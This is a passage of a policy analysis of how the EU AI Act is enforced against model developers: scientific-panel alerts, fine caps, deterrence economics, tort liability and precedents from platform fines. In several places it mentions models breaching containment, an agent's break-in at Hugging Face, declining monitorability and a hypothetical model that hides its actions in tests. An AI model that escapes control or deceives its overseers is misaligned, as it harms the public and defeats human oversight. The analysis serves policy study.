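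The Commission or the panel's secretariat also appoints the rapporteur. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service. Members who begin an alert themselves therefore seem to need officials' cooperation before they can ask a company anything. ICCL wanted the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets because panel members are already bound by professional secrecy, but the Commission kept them.

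The panel can also use published research and what its members learn through their own work. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside parties. But the conclusions are public, so a company is unlikely to reveal a serious weakness at a hearing.

### An alert about a new model

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027 and keeps it on its own servers. The table follows a hypothetical alert about the model and separates legal time limits from assumed durations.

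| Date in 2027 | What happens | Weeks since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company releases the model | |
| 8 March | Researchers report that the model helps with a difficult step in making a pathogen, and a panel member starts work | 1 (assumed) |
| 15 March | The panel has a rapporteur, and 20 members authorise a request for the company's own test results | 1 (assumed) |
| 29 March | The AI Office approves the request | 2 (legal limit) |
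| 19 April | The company has answered, and three panel members have read the answer | 3 (assumed) |
| 3 May | 31 members approve the alert | 2 (assumed) |
| 10 May | The AI Office asks the panel for more information | 1 (assumed) |
| 17 May | The panel replies, which completes the alert | 1 (assumed) |
| 31 May | The AI Office decides to evaluate the model | 2 (legal limit) |
| 30 August | The evaluation ends | 13 (assumed) |
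| 13 September | The Commission requests extra safeguards | 2 (assumed) |

The process takes 28 weeks, and the model stays on sale throughout. The AI Office's two deadlines account for only four of those weeks. The evaluation takes almost half the time, and the Commission decides how long it lasts. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) asked for longer evaluations of riskier models. More time should improve the tests, but it also leaves the public exposed for longer unless the Commission restricts the model in the meantime.

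The response could be much faster, because two weeks is a maximum. If the researchers' findings were clear, the panel could skip the request for information and approve an alert by 12 March, and the AI Office could respond the same day. The Commission might then issue an urgent order within days if it also found a prima facie breach. But if the evidence is already public, the AI Office can act on it without an alert. If the company had published the weights on 1 March, even this faster response would be too late to recover the copies.

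An alert before release would be more useful, and Article 90 does not require the model to be on the market. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act before release. The panel would also seldom know enough about an unreleased model to issue a warning, unless the company or a whistleblower had shared information.

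### The panel's first months

The panel has been able to issue alerts since 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives for the article's entry into force. No alert was public by early December 2026. The panel may have sent one in confidence, but the Commission has not mentioned any in its accounts of the panel's work.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. According to the European Commission, they discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models. They also discussed monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The same day, Virkkunen said Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The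 News International, 2026).

The panel then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. When the panel met again on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its first projects.

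An alert about the best-known incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, would probably have added little, since OpenAI had already told the AI Office about it. But Herbosch (2026), a member of the panel, warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, written with Hannes Bastians, that companies may not have to report future incidents. If he is right, the panel's own sources will matter more. The panel's help with writing questions is useful only while officials want to ask them. The alert procedure matters most when the panel is worried and the AI Office is not, but there is no public sign that this has happened yet.

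### Concrete and identifiable

Article 90 suits a danger that someone has already demonstrated. If researchers show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the panel can name the model, describe the harm and point to the evidence. The article is harder to use when a danger is new or uncertain, yet waiting for proof could do the most damage in those cases if the harm is irreversible.

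The Hugging Face break-in involved both kinds of danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body set up by the UN General Assembly, studied it in September and summarised its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel distinguished what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

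An alert under Article 90 has to concern a particular model. A model that has already broken into another company's systems clearly poses a concrete risk under that article, but the possibility that some later model will evade every safeguard is not yet tied to a particular model. Recursive self-improvement and declining monitorability raise the same problem because they are trends across the industry. The panel can write an opinion about these trends, but an opinion does not start the two-week deadline.

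The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, and the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A small chance of an enormous harm could therefore justify a warning if the panel described precisely how it might come about. For example, a model might have access to its developer's training systems, a record of hiding its actions in tests, and reasoning that monitors can no longer follow. The risk from such a model would arguably be concrete and identifiable, even if nobody had shown that it would cause a catastrophe.

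A cautious majority of the panel might still want a risk demonstrated before issuing a warning. *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (European Commission, 2025) described the panel's task more loosely than Article 90 does, as alerting the AI Office to "emerging risks". That wording is closer to what is needed for irreversible harm, but a press release does not change the law. Legislators could add a third ground to Article 90 for uncertain risks of irreversible harm, and limit the response at first to questions and an evaluation.

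### How many experts should have to agree

The draft rules required a qualified majority to issue an alert. The Commission lowered this to a simple majority, citing the possible implications of an alert for the provider.

There are good reasons for a high bar. False alarms would take up the time of a small evaluation unit, which Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put at 36 people. Ten false alarms a year, each occupying ten people for two weeks, would use about an eighth of the unit's working time, and far more if any led to full evaluations. A leaked alert could also scare off a company's customers, and the company has no right under the regulation to a hearing before the panel votes. And if the panel's first few alerts proved unfounded, officials might take the next one less seriously.

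A company may also doubt the fairness of an evaluation if one of the evaluators voted for the alert that led to it. Under the panel's rules, the Commission must take a member off a panel task if the member's work on an evaluation could compromise that task, but this does not stop someone who voted for an alert from later joining the evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute argued for the lower bar in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). It said a qualified majority could lead to deadlock and long deliberation, and was unnecessary because an alert does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class. The same argument supports going below a simple majority. The panel covers many fields, and a danger in biology may be clear to only a handful of its members.

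The threshold for urgent alerts should probably be lower still, perhaps the one third of members needed to authorise a request for information. An unnecessary alert takes up some of officials' time and may embarrass a company, whereas failing to send a necessary one could contribute to irreversible harm. The AI Office would still make the decision, so a mistaken minority could not take a product off the market. To protect the panel's credibility, each alert could state how many members supported it and why others disagreed. But a lower threshold would achieve little if the AI Office could still close an alert without giving reasons.

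## Fines capped at a share of turnover

If a company ignores the AI Office's questions, shuts out its evaluators or refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission's main response is a fine. The Commission can also fine a company for neglecting its safety duties, but it has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had so far only requested information, and that the first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, could open that month or in January.

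### One ceiling for every breach

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the largest possible fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it can fine four kinds of conduct:

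- breaking the Act's rules for models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks
- failing to supply information or documents, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, such as a withdrawal
- failing to give evaluators access to the model

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. He may have been thinking of Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, the lowest tier in Article 99 is for giving false or incomplete information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify AI products.

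The difference matters because a lower fine for withholding documents would give companies a reason to hide evidence of serious breaches. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a 3 per cent cap of €600 million. If its documents have an 80 per cent chance of proving a breach that carries the maximum fine, handing them over costs it €480 million on average. If the fine for refusing were capped at 1 per cent, the company could refuse and pay €200 million. Under the actual rule, refusing could cost it the full €600 million.

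The 3 per cent cap is low by EU standards. Christoph notes that the maximum is 6 per cent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and 4 per cent in its data protection law. Mishcon's *Article 99* shows that the AI Act itself allows up to 7 per cent or €35 million for the practices it bans outright. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions can therefore be fined a higher percentage of turnover than a developer that neglects the risk of biological weapons. A company can easily tell whether it is breaking a ban, whereas "assess and mitigate" leaves room for honest disagreement. That difference could be used to defend the lower cap, but it is a better reason to impose small fines in doubtful cases than to limit fines when the breach is clear.

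### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens a fining case. After opening one, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. Under the Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. It can also see the documents cited in the findings, with other people's business secrets redacted. A few outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the file without those redactions, but they may not share what they learn with the company.

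The Commission then decides whether to impose a fine, considering the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the company has made. The regulation sets no deadline for this decision.

The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Mishcon's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so it can cancel or reduce the Commission's fine. It can also increase the fine, which makes an appeal somewhat risky. A mistaken fine is still easier to correct than most other mistakes in this field, because the company gets its money back and a useful model can stay on sale throughout.

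The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the breach or, if the breach is ongoing, within five years of the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, but the total may not exceed ten years plus any time spent in court. Suppose a company skips a test in 2027, runs it in 2028, and the delay is discovered only in 2034 because criminals are using a stolen copy of the model. If no one investigated in the meantime, the Commission can no longer fine the company for the delay.

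### Probably no daily penalties

A single fine puts no further pressure on a company that has decided to pay it and carry on. Many EU laws therefore add periodic penalty payments, which add up for each day the company fails to comply. The Digital Services Act allows up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover.

The Commission probably can't impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101 lets it impose fines up to a ceiling. A later sentence lists what to consider when fixing "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but nothing in the article creates such a payment or sets its rate. The phrase may be left over from another law. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 mentions periodic payments only in its rules on limitation periods, and an implementing regulation cannot add a penalty that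 the Act lacks.

The Commission could instead impose a second fine. A company that has been fined for neglecting a risk and then ignores a request to fix it has committed a new breach. But each fine requires its own preliminary findings and at least another 21 days. Daily penalties would suit an urgent request for information much better, and legislators could add them with a short amendment.

### How large a fine would have to be

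The economist Gary Becker (1968) laid the foundations for the standard analysis of fines in *Crime and Punishment*. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule and does harm H to others, and the authority catches it with probability p and imposes a fine F. The company expects to pay p × F, so it breaks the rule whenever G is larger than that. Society would want it to do so only if G were larger than H. The two conditions match when p × F = H, which gives

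F = H / p.

If a breach does €10 million of harm and the authority catches one offender in four, the fine should be €40 million. Becker also observed that catching offenders is expensive while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a society can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. But this works only if the law allows the higher fine and the offender can pay it.

Suppose the company with the €20 billion turnover could earn an extra €700 million in profit by releasing a model a few months early, without finishing its risk assessment. The early release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that costs €1 trillion. The expected harm is €1 billion, more than the profit, so the company should wait.

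If the authority could act only after a catastrophe, and could identify the culprit half the time, the fine under the formula would have to be €2 trillion, or a hundred years of turnover. The cap is €600 million, which adds only €300,000 to the expected cost of early release after multiplying by the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of being caught.

### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

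Removing the cap would help less than it seems, because the company can't pay €2 trillion. If its shares are worth €200 billion and a catastrophe would make them worthless, its owners face an expected loss of €200 million from early release. That is much more than €300,000 but well below the profit of €700 million.

A judgment-proof company also spends too little on reducing risk. A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save society €500 million on average but the owners only €100 million. The owners would therefore reject it if it cost €150 million, although it would be worth more than three times that to society.

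The leading developers are rich but would still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owed after a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, based on its prospectus. The company then sold about 956 million new shares to the public at $83 each, raising some $79 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). The two sums total about $200 billion. But Tully also counted $630 billion in contracts for computing power, 70 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. After a catastrophe, its suppliers would compete with the victims for that money.

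OpenAI had total assets of just over $50 billion at the end of 2025, about half in cash (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). It has since raised $122 billion from investors, but that doesn't change the conclusion. The companies' market values are much higher than their cash, but nobody could use that value to pay victims, because the shares would collapse with the company.

Insurance normally fills this gap. However, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) adds that some of the company's contracts with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims. Even with unlimited liability, a claimant can in practice collect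 only what the company has.

If a harm destroys the authorities and the courts, the probability of punishment (p in Becker's formula) is zero, and no fine is large enough to deter it. Any penalty would have to come before the harm. Not all irreversible harms raise this problem, since a man-made epidemic that killed 100,000 people would leave Europe's courts able to function.

### Fining the breach instead of the harm

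Article 101 does let the Commission fine a company for a poor risk assessment even if no harm has occurred. Shavell (1993) explains in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* that a penalty for a dangerous act can be much smaller than a penalty for the harm, because it only has to reflect the harm that the act causes on average. More companies can afford the smaller penalty, so it still deters those that could never pay for the harm itself.

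In the example, the average harm from early release is €1 billion. If the Commission detects half of such breaches, the formula gives a fine of €2 billion instead of €2 trillion. A €2 billion fine is still more than three times the cap, but a smaller one may be enough to stop this release, because the owners would also lose their shares in a catastrophe. The table applies each EU cap to the same company and assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine on half of all offenders.

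| Cap | Where it applies | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Expected fine plus the owners' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | General-purpose AI models | €600 million | €300 million | €500 million |
| 4% | Data protection | €800 million | €400 million | €600 million |
| 6% | Online platforms | €1.2 billion | €600 million | €800 million |
| 7% | Banned AI practices | €1.4 billion | €700 million | €900 million |

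With a gain of €700 million, the company releases early under the first two caps and waits under the other two. The 3 per cent cap would be enough to make it wait if the Commission caught more than five in six offenders, so the AI Office's staffing matters at least as much as the percentage in the Act. If early release were worth only €400 million, the 3 per cent cap would work even if half of breaches went undetected.

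These figures are invented, but they show that fines for breaches are a serious tool, while fines imposed only after a catastrophe are nearly useless. This is the best defence of the EU's approach, and I expect it to hold for most ordinary carelessness, though it has limits.

Fining breaches before any harm occurs works only if the dangerous act is also a breach. A company that tests its model carefully and finds nothing has not been negligent, even if the model is dangerous. The authority also has to judge the risk in advance, which it need not do when it punishes actual harm. If officials can't tell a one-in-a-thousand danger from a one-in-a-million danger, they won't know which breaches deserve the maximum fine. And it may be hard to persuade a court that a missing test justifies a fine of €600 million when nobody has been hurt. The Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive,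 and a company will argue that such a fine is disproportionate.

Setting fines too high also has drawbacks. A company that fears a huge fine for an honest mistake may hold back a harmless model or spend its safety budget on paperwork that protects it in court. The negligence requirement reduces this risk, and a clear list of required tests would reduce it further.

### What the cap means for three developers

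The cap depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which presumably means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law. For very fast-growing companies, the cap therefore depends heavily on the date of the decision.

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, which means it took in $138 million in less than a day. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter matches the third, though, a fine in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion, eleven times the 2026 maximum.

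OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026) reports. Christoph puts the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, which implies a turnover of over €300 billion.

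| Company | Cap for a fine in 2026 | Cap at the more recent pace of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $138 million | about $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI | about $392 million | about $1.2 billion |
| Alphabet | more than €9 billion | no estimate |

The Commission could hardly finish a case before 2027, so the second column of figures is more relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI. Even these amounts may be small compared with the value of an early release. If a new model raised Anthropic's weekly revenue by a tenth, or about $130 million, and computing costs took half of that, roughly as they did in the second quarter, the company would earn an extra $138 million after computing costs in about two weeks and $1.5 billion in about five months. If detection were likely, releasing a model a few weeks early would probably not be worth the higher fine, but releasing it half a year early might be.

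Alphabet's cap is currently more than 60 times Anthropic's, although both companies build the most capable class of models. Most of the difference comes from Alphabet's other businesses, such as advertising, which don't affect how dangerous its models are. A turnover cap keeps fines within what a company can pay, but it is a poor measure of the harm from a breach or the company's gain from it. Legislators could let the Commission go above 3 per cent when the company's profit from the breach exceeded that cap, so that a company's small size never made breaking the rules profitable.

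The Act also leaves unclear whose turnover counts. Article 99 refers to an "undertaking", which in EU competition law usually includes the parent company, but Article 101 refers only to the provider. A group that put its model into a subsidiary with few sales might therefore argue for a much lower cap. EU courts would probably look at the whole group, but an explicit rule would remove the temptation to try this.

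### Making small harms pay for large ones

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes private lawsuits as another way to penalise companies for risking catastrophe. Courts can't make a company pay for a catastrophe too large to compensate, but a model that could cause one may well cause smaller harms of a similar kind first. In those smaller cases, Weil would let courts charge the company for the catastrophe it risked by adding punitive damages, which are payments on top of what the victim lost.

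In the running example, the company can pay €200 billion of a €1 trillion loss. If the chance of that loss is one in a thousand, the other €800 billion amounts to €800 million of expected harm that the company would never pay for. Suppose the model will probably also cause 20 smaller incidents, in which it escapes its operators' control and does €1 million of damage each time. A court would add €40 million to the damages for each incident, so over all 20 the company would pay the missing €800 million. If it made the model safer, it would have fewer incidents and pay less.

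The proposal is attractive partly because it does not depend on officials noticing a breach. Victims bring the cases, and a developer pays for the risk it created even if it followed every rule, so it has a reason to look for safeguards that no regulator has thought of.

But the proposal works only if smaller harms come before the catastrophe. That may happen with an AI agent that escapes control, and the Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate for such a harm. With a biological weapon, the first successful misuse could itself be the catastrophe. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide small incidents, since each would cost them €41 million instead of €1 million. Or they might train away the visible failures without fixing the deeper fault. To address this last problem, Weil would direct the largest awards to the harms whose prevention would most reduce the catastrophic risk.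 That is the right principle, but judges and juries would have to estimate the size of that reduction, on which experts disagree.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, and in the example they are forty times that compensation. In 2007 it ruled that courts may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Most EU countries do not award punitive damages. The Commission could borrow part of the idea by treating a small incident as evidence of a grave breach when it sets a fine. That would require no new law, but the 3 per cent cap would still apply.

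### Customers, investors and managers

A company may fear losing customers more than it fears a fine. According to Dina, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. If one of the two provided half of that, losing it would cost Anthropic about 12 per cent of its revenue, four times the maximum fine. A customer could also leave within days of an incident, long before the Commission sent its preliminary findings.

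Anthropic lists reputational harm among its business risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm it, even if its own models were not to blame. This weakens a company's reputational incentive to be careful, because part of the damage from its carelessness falls on its competitors.

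Companies also suffer more reputational damage from harm that has happened than from a risk of harm. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still paid more per share than the $70 to $78 the company had expected, perhaps because they thought its rivals were no safer or admired its honesty.

Competition creates the opposite incentive. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also admits that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A company that expects to fail if it falls behind has less to lose from taking a risk,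 so the threat of losing its market value may stop deterring it when the race is closest.

Punishing managers personally is another way to deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for. A manager can't pay for a catastrophe either, but may fear prison or a ban from the industry more than a fine that shareholders pay. Article 101 applies only to providers, not to the people who run them. US law makes chief executives certify their company's accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The EU could require a named executive to sign each model's risk report, and national criminal law could punish deliberate lies in it.

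The offence would have to be filing a false report, not causing a catastrophe. People who might die in a catastrophe already have the strongest reason to avoid one, but some still build the technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Someone can hold that view and still go ahead, for instance because they believe less careful companies would otherwise build it first. The threat of prison after a catastrophe would not deter such a person, but the threat of prison for hiding a failed test might. Extending personal liability to honest errors of judgement could drive careful people out of these jobs and leave the decisions to people who worry less.

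## The Commission's record of fining online platforms

The Commission has not yet fined a model developer, but it has fined several online platforms under two other digital laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal goods, a duty similar to the one the AI Act places on developers of the most capable models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans unfair conduct by very large digital companies, such as ranking their own services above their rivals'. Cases under both laws follow the same steps as AI Act fining cases.

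### The case against X

The DSA has applied to X, formerly Twitter, since 28 August 2023. X's first risk assessment was due that day and arrived 17 days late. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives the dates of the later steps.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Opening to preliminary findings | 18 December 2023 to 12 July 2024 | 207 |
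| Preliminary findings to X's reply | 12 July to 26 September 2024 | 76 |
| X's reply to the fine | 26 September 2024 to 5 December 2025 | 435 |

About 60 per cent of the 718 days passed after X had replied. The Commission twice gave X more time, but the extensions added only seven weeks. The decision mentions few steps from the last 14 months. X asked for feedback in February 2025, the Commission answered that it would examine X's points carefully, and in June the Commission asked about a change in X's corporate structure. Giving a model provider 21 days to reply, as the AI Act does, will therefore do little to shorten a case if the Commission deliberates as long as it did here.

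The Commission fined X €45 million for its blue checkmark, which once showed that Twitter had verified an account but which anyone could now buy. It added €35 million for a poor public archive of advertisements and €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months and were still going on. The Commission had also opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. This part of the case is the most like the AI Act, but the December decision did not cover it.

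The fine falls jointly on X, Elon Musk personally and two holding companies, one of which is the parent of the AI developer xAI. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains that the Commission borrowed this approach from competition law, which can treat companies under one owner as a single economic unit. The Commission rejected X's argument that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover should count, because the DSA's definition of turnover refers to an "undertaking". The AI Act's article on fining model providers does not use that word, so an AI company that made the same argument would have a better case than X did.

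X went to court but still had to pay the fine or provide a financial guarantee while the case was pending. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported in March that X had paid. The same month, X proposed changes to the checkmark, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026).

The other two breaches took longer to address. The Commission approved X's plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access on 16 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it with clarifications. X then had six months to carry it out, so full compliance is due in January 2027, 37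 months after the case opened. An audit will follow.

### Seven fines compared

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. On the same day it fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or accept the use of their personal data for advertising. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) covers two more DMA fines, one for favouring Google's own services in search results and one for restrictions on app developers.

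The other two cases are closer to the AI Act because they concern poor risk assessments. The Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu in May 2026. In *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called Temu's assessment unspecific and poorly supported by evidence. In July the Commission fined AliExpress, which had overstated how well it detected and removed illegal products, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

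| Company | Law | Opened | Fined | Days | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 | €500m | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Meta | DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 394 | €200m | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| X | DSA | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 718 | €120m | at most 6% | at most 33% |
| Temu | DSA | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 574 | €200m | about 0.4% | about 7% |
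| AliExpress | DSA | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 858 | €550m | about 0.4% | about 7% |
| Google Search | DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 850 | €460m | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google Play | DMA | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 850 | €430m | 0.12% | 1.2% |

The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 10 per cent under the DMA for a first offence. The share for Google Search comes from *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), and the share for Google Play follows from it. The figures for Temu and AliExpress are rough and assume annual revenue of €50 billion for Temu's parent company and €125 billion for AliExpress's.

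X's turnover is blacked out in the published decision, but the Commission states that the €120 million fine is no more than 6 per cent of it, so X's turnover was at least €2 billion. Since the 6 per cent ceiling applies to each of the three breaches separately, the combined maximum fine was at least €360 million, and much more if the turnover of all Musk's companies counts.

The median time from opening a case to issuing a fine is 718 days, almost two years. This probably understates how long cases take, because the table leaves out those still running. For example, the Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and did not send preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). That part of the case has lasted more than 31 months without a decision.

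The median fine is 1.4 per cent of the legal maximum. At that rate, a fine on Anthropic in 2027 would be about $21 million, less than three hours of its recent revenue, when the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Even at the 7 per cent that Temu and AliExpress paid, it would be about $105 million. The calculations in the previous section used the maximum fine, so they greatly overstate the deterrent if the Commission treats AI companies as it has treated platforms.

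The Commission might be stricter with AI companies. It told Eunews (2025) that the DSA requires proportionate fines, not a set percentage, and neglecting a risk of mass death is much graver than misleading users with a checkmark. But the Commission also reduced X's fine because the DSA was new, and Jahangir reports that it took the early stage of enforcement into account for AliExpress too. The AI Act is even newer, and the first companies fined under it will surely ask for the same reduction. The Commission should refuse if the breach created a risk of irreversible harm.

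### Pressure from Washington

US politicians have attacked these laws for years. In February 2025, two members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commission that the DMA targeted American companies and that its fines amounted to taxes (Euronews, 2025). Shortly after the X fine, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. The House Judiciary Committee then released the confidential decision against X months before the Commission published it, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

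In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). US pressure has also involved trade. In July the Commission fined Google €890m while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026).

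The Commission still fines American companies, but it is harder to tell whether the pressure has made it slower or more lenient. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called X's fine lower than expected. Apple, Meta and Google also paid a smaller share of their turnover than the two Chinese marketplaces. But those three broke a different law from the marketplaces, and X, also American, may have paid the largest share of all. The long wait after X's reply overlapped with the change of US president, though nothing in the decision connects the two.

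For AI, hesitation by the Commission is a bigger concern than the size of its fines. Most leading developers outside China are American, and an order to keep a new American model off the European market would probably provoke a stronger reaction than any fine on this list. If officials expect a trade dispute, they may wait for stronger evidence than the law requires.

### A suspension in one week

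The Commission has acted much faster when it wanted to stop a product. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. It gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission was worried about addiction, especially among children.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on their risks. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide that assessment for its rewards feature, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to order a suspension. Two days later TikTok itself suspended the rewards. In August, 105 days after the case opened, it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

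The Commission could move this quickly partly because the breach was easy to prove. It only had to show that a required document was missing, not that the rewards had harmed anyone. If an AI company released a model without completing its risk assessment, the breach would be similarly easy to prove, and the company could withdraw the model just as quickly if it ran on the company's own servers.

But TikTok gave up very little, since the rewards were a small experiment in two countries. A frontier model can bring in billions. The DSA also expressly allows interim measures, while the AI Act is less clear about them. A developer with a valuable model might therefore refuse to back down and make the Commission issue a formal order. Competition law allows such orders too, but the one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 took 112 days and was the first in 18 years.

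### Fifteen years in court

A company that challenges a fine can keep the law uncertain for much longer. In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates that discouraged them from buying a rival's chips. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but in 2017 the Court of Justice, which hears appeals from it, sent the case back. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because it found the Commission's analysis of the rebates' effects inadequate. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in October 2024, more than 15 years after the Commission's decision.

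The dispute continued after that judgment because the Commission had imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023 for conduct that the judgment left untouched. In December 2025 the General Court cut this fine to about €237 million.

Intel had to comply during the appeal, so a long appeal does not by itself leave a danger in place. Its main drawback is that everyone else remains unsure what the law requires. But the reason for the annulment is worrying for AI cases. If judges reject a detailed economic analysis of past sales, they may be even harder to convince about the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Cases based on a missing test or an incomplete report should hold up better on appeal, because the Commission can prove those failures without predicting anything.

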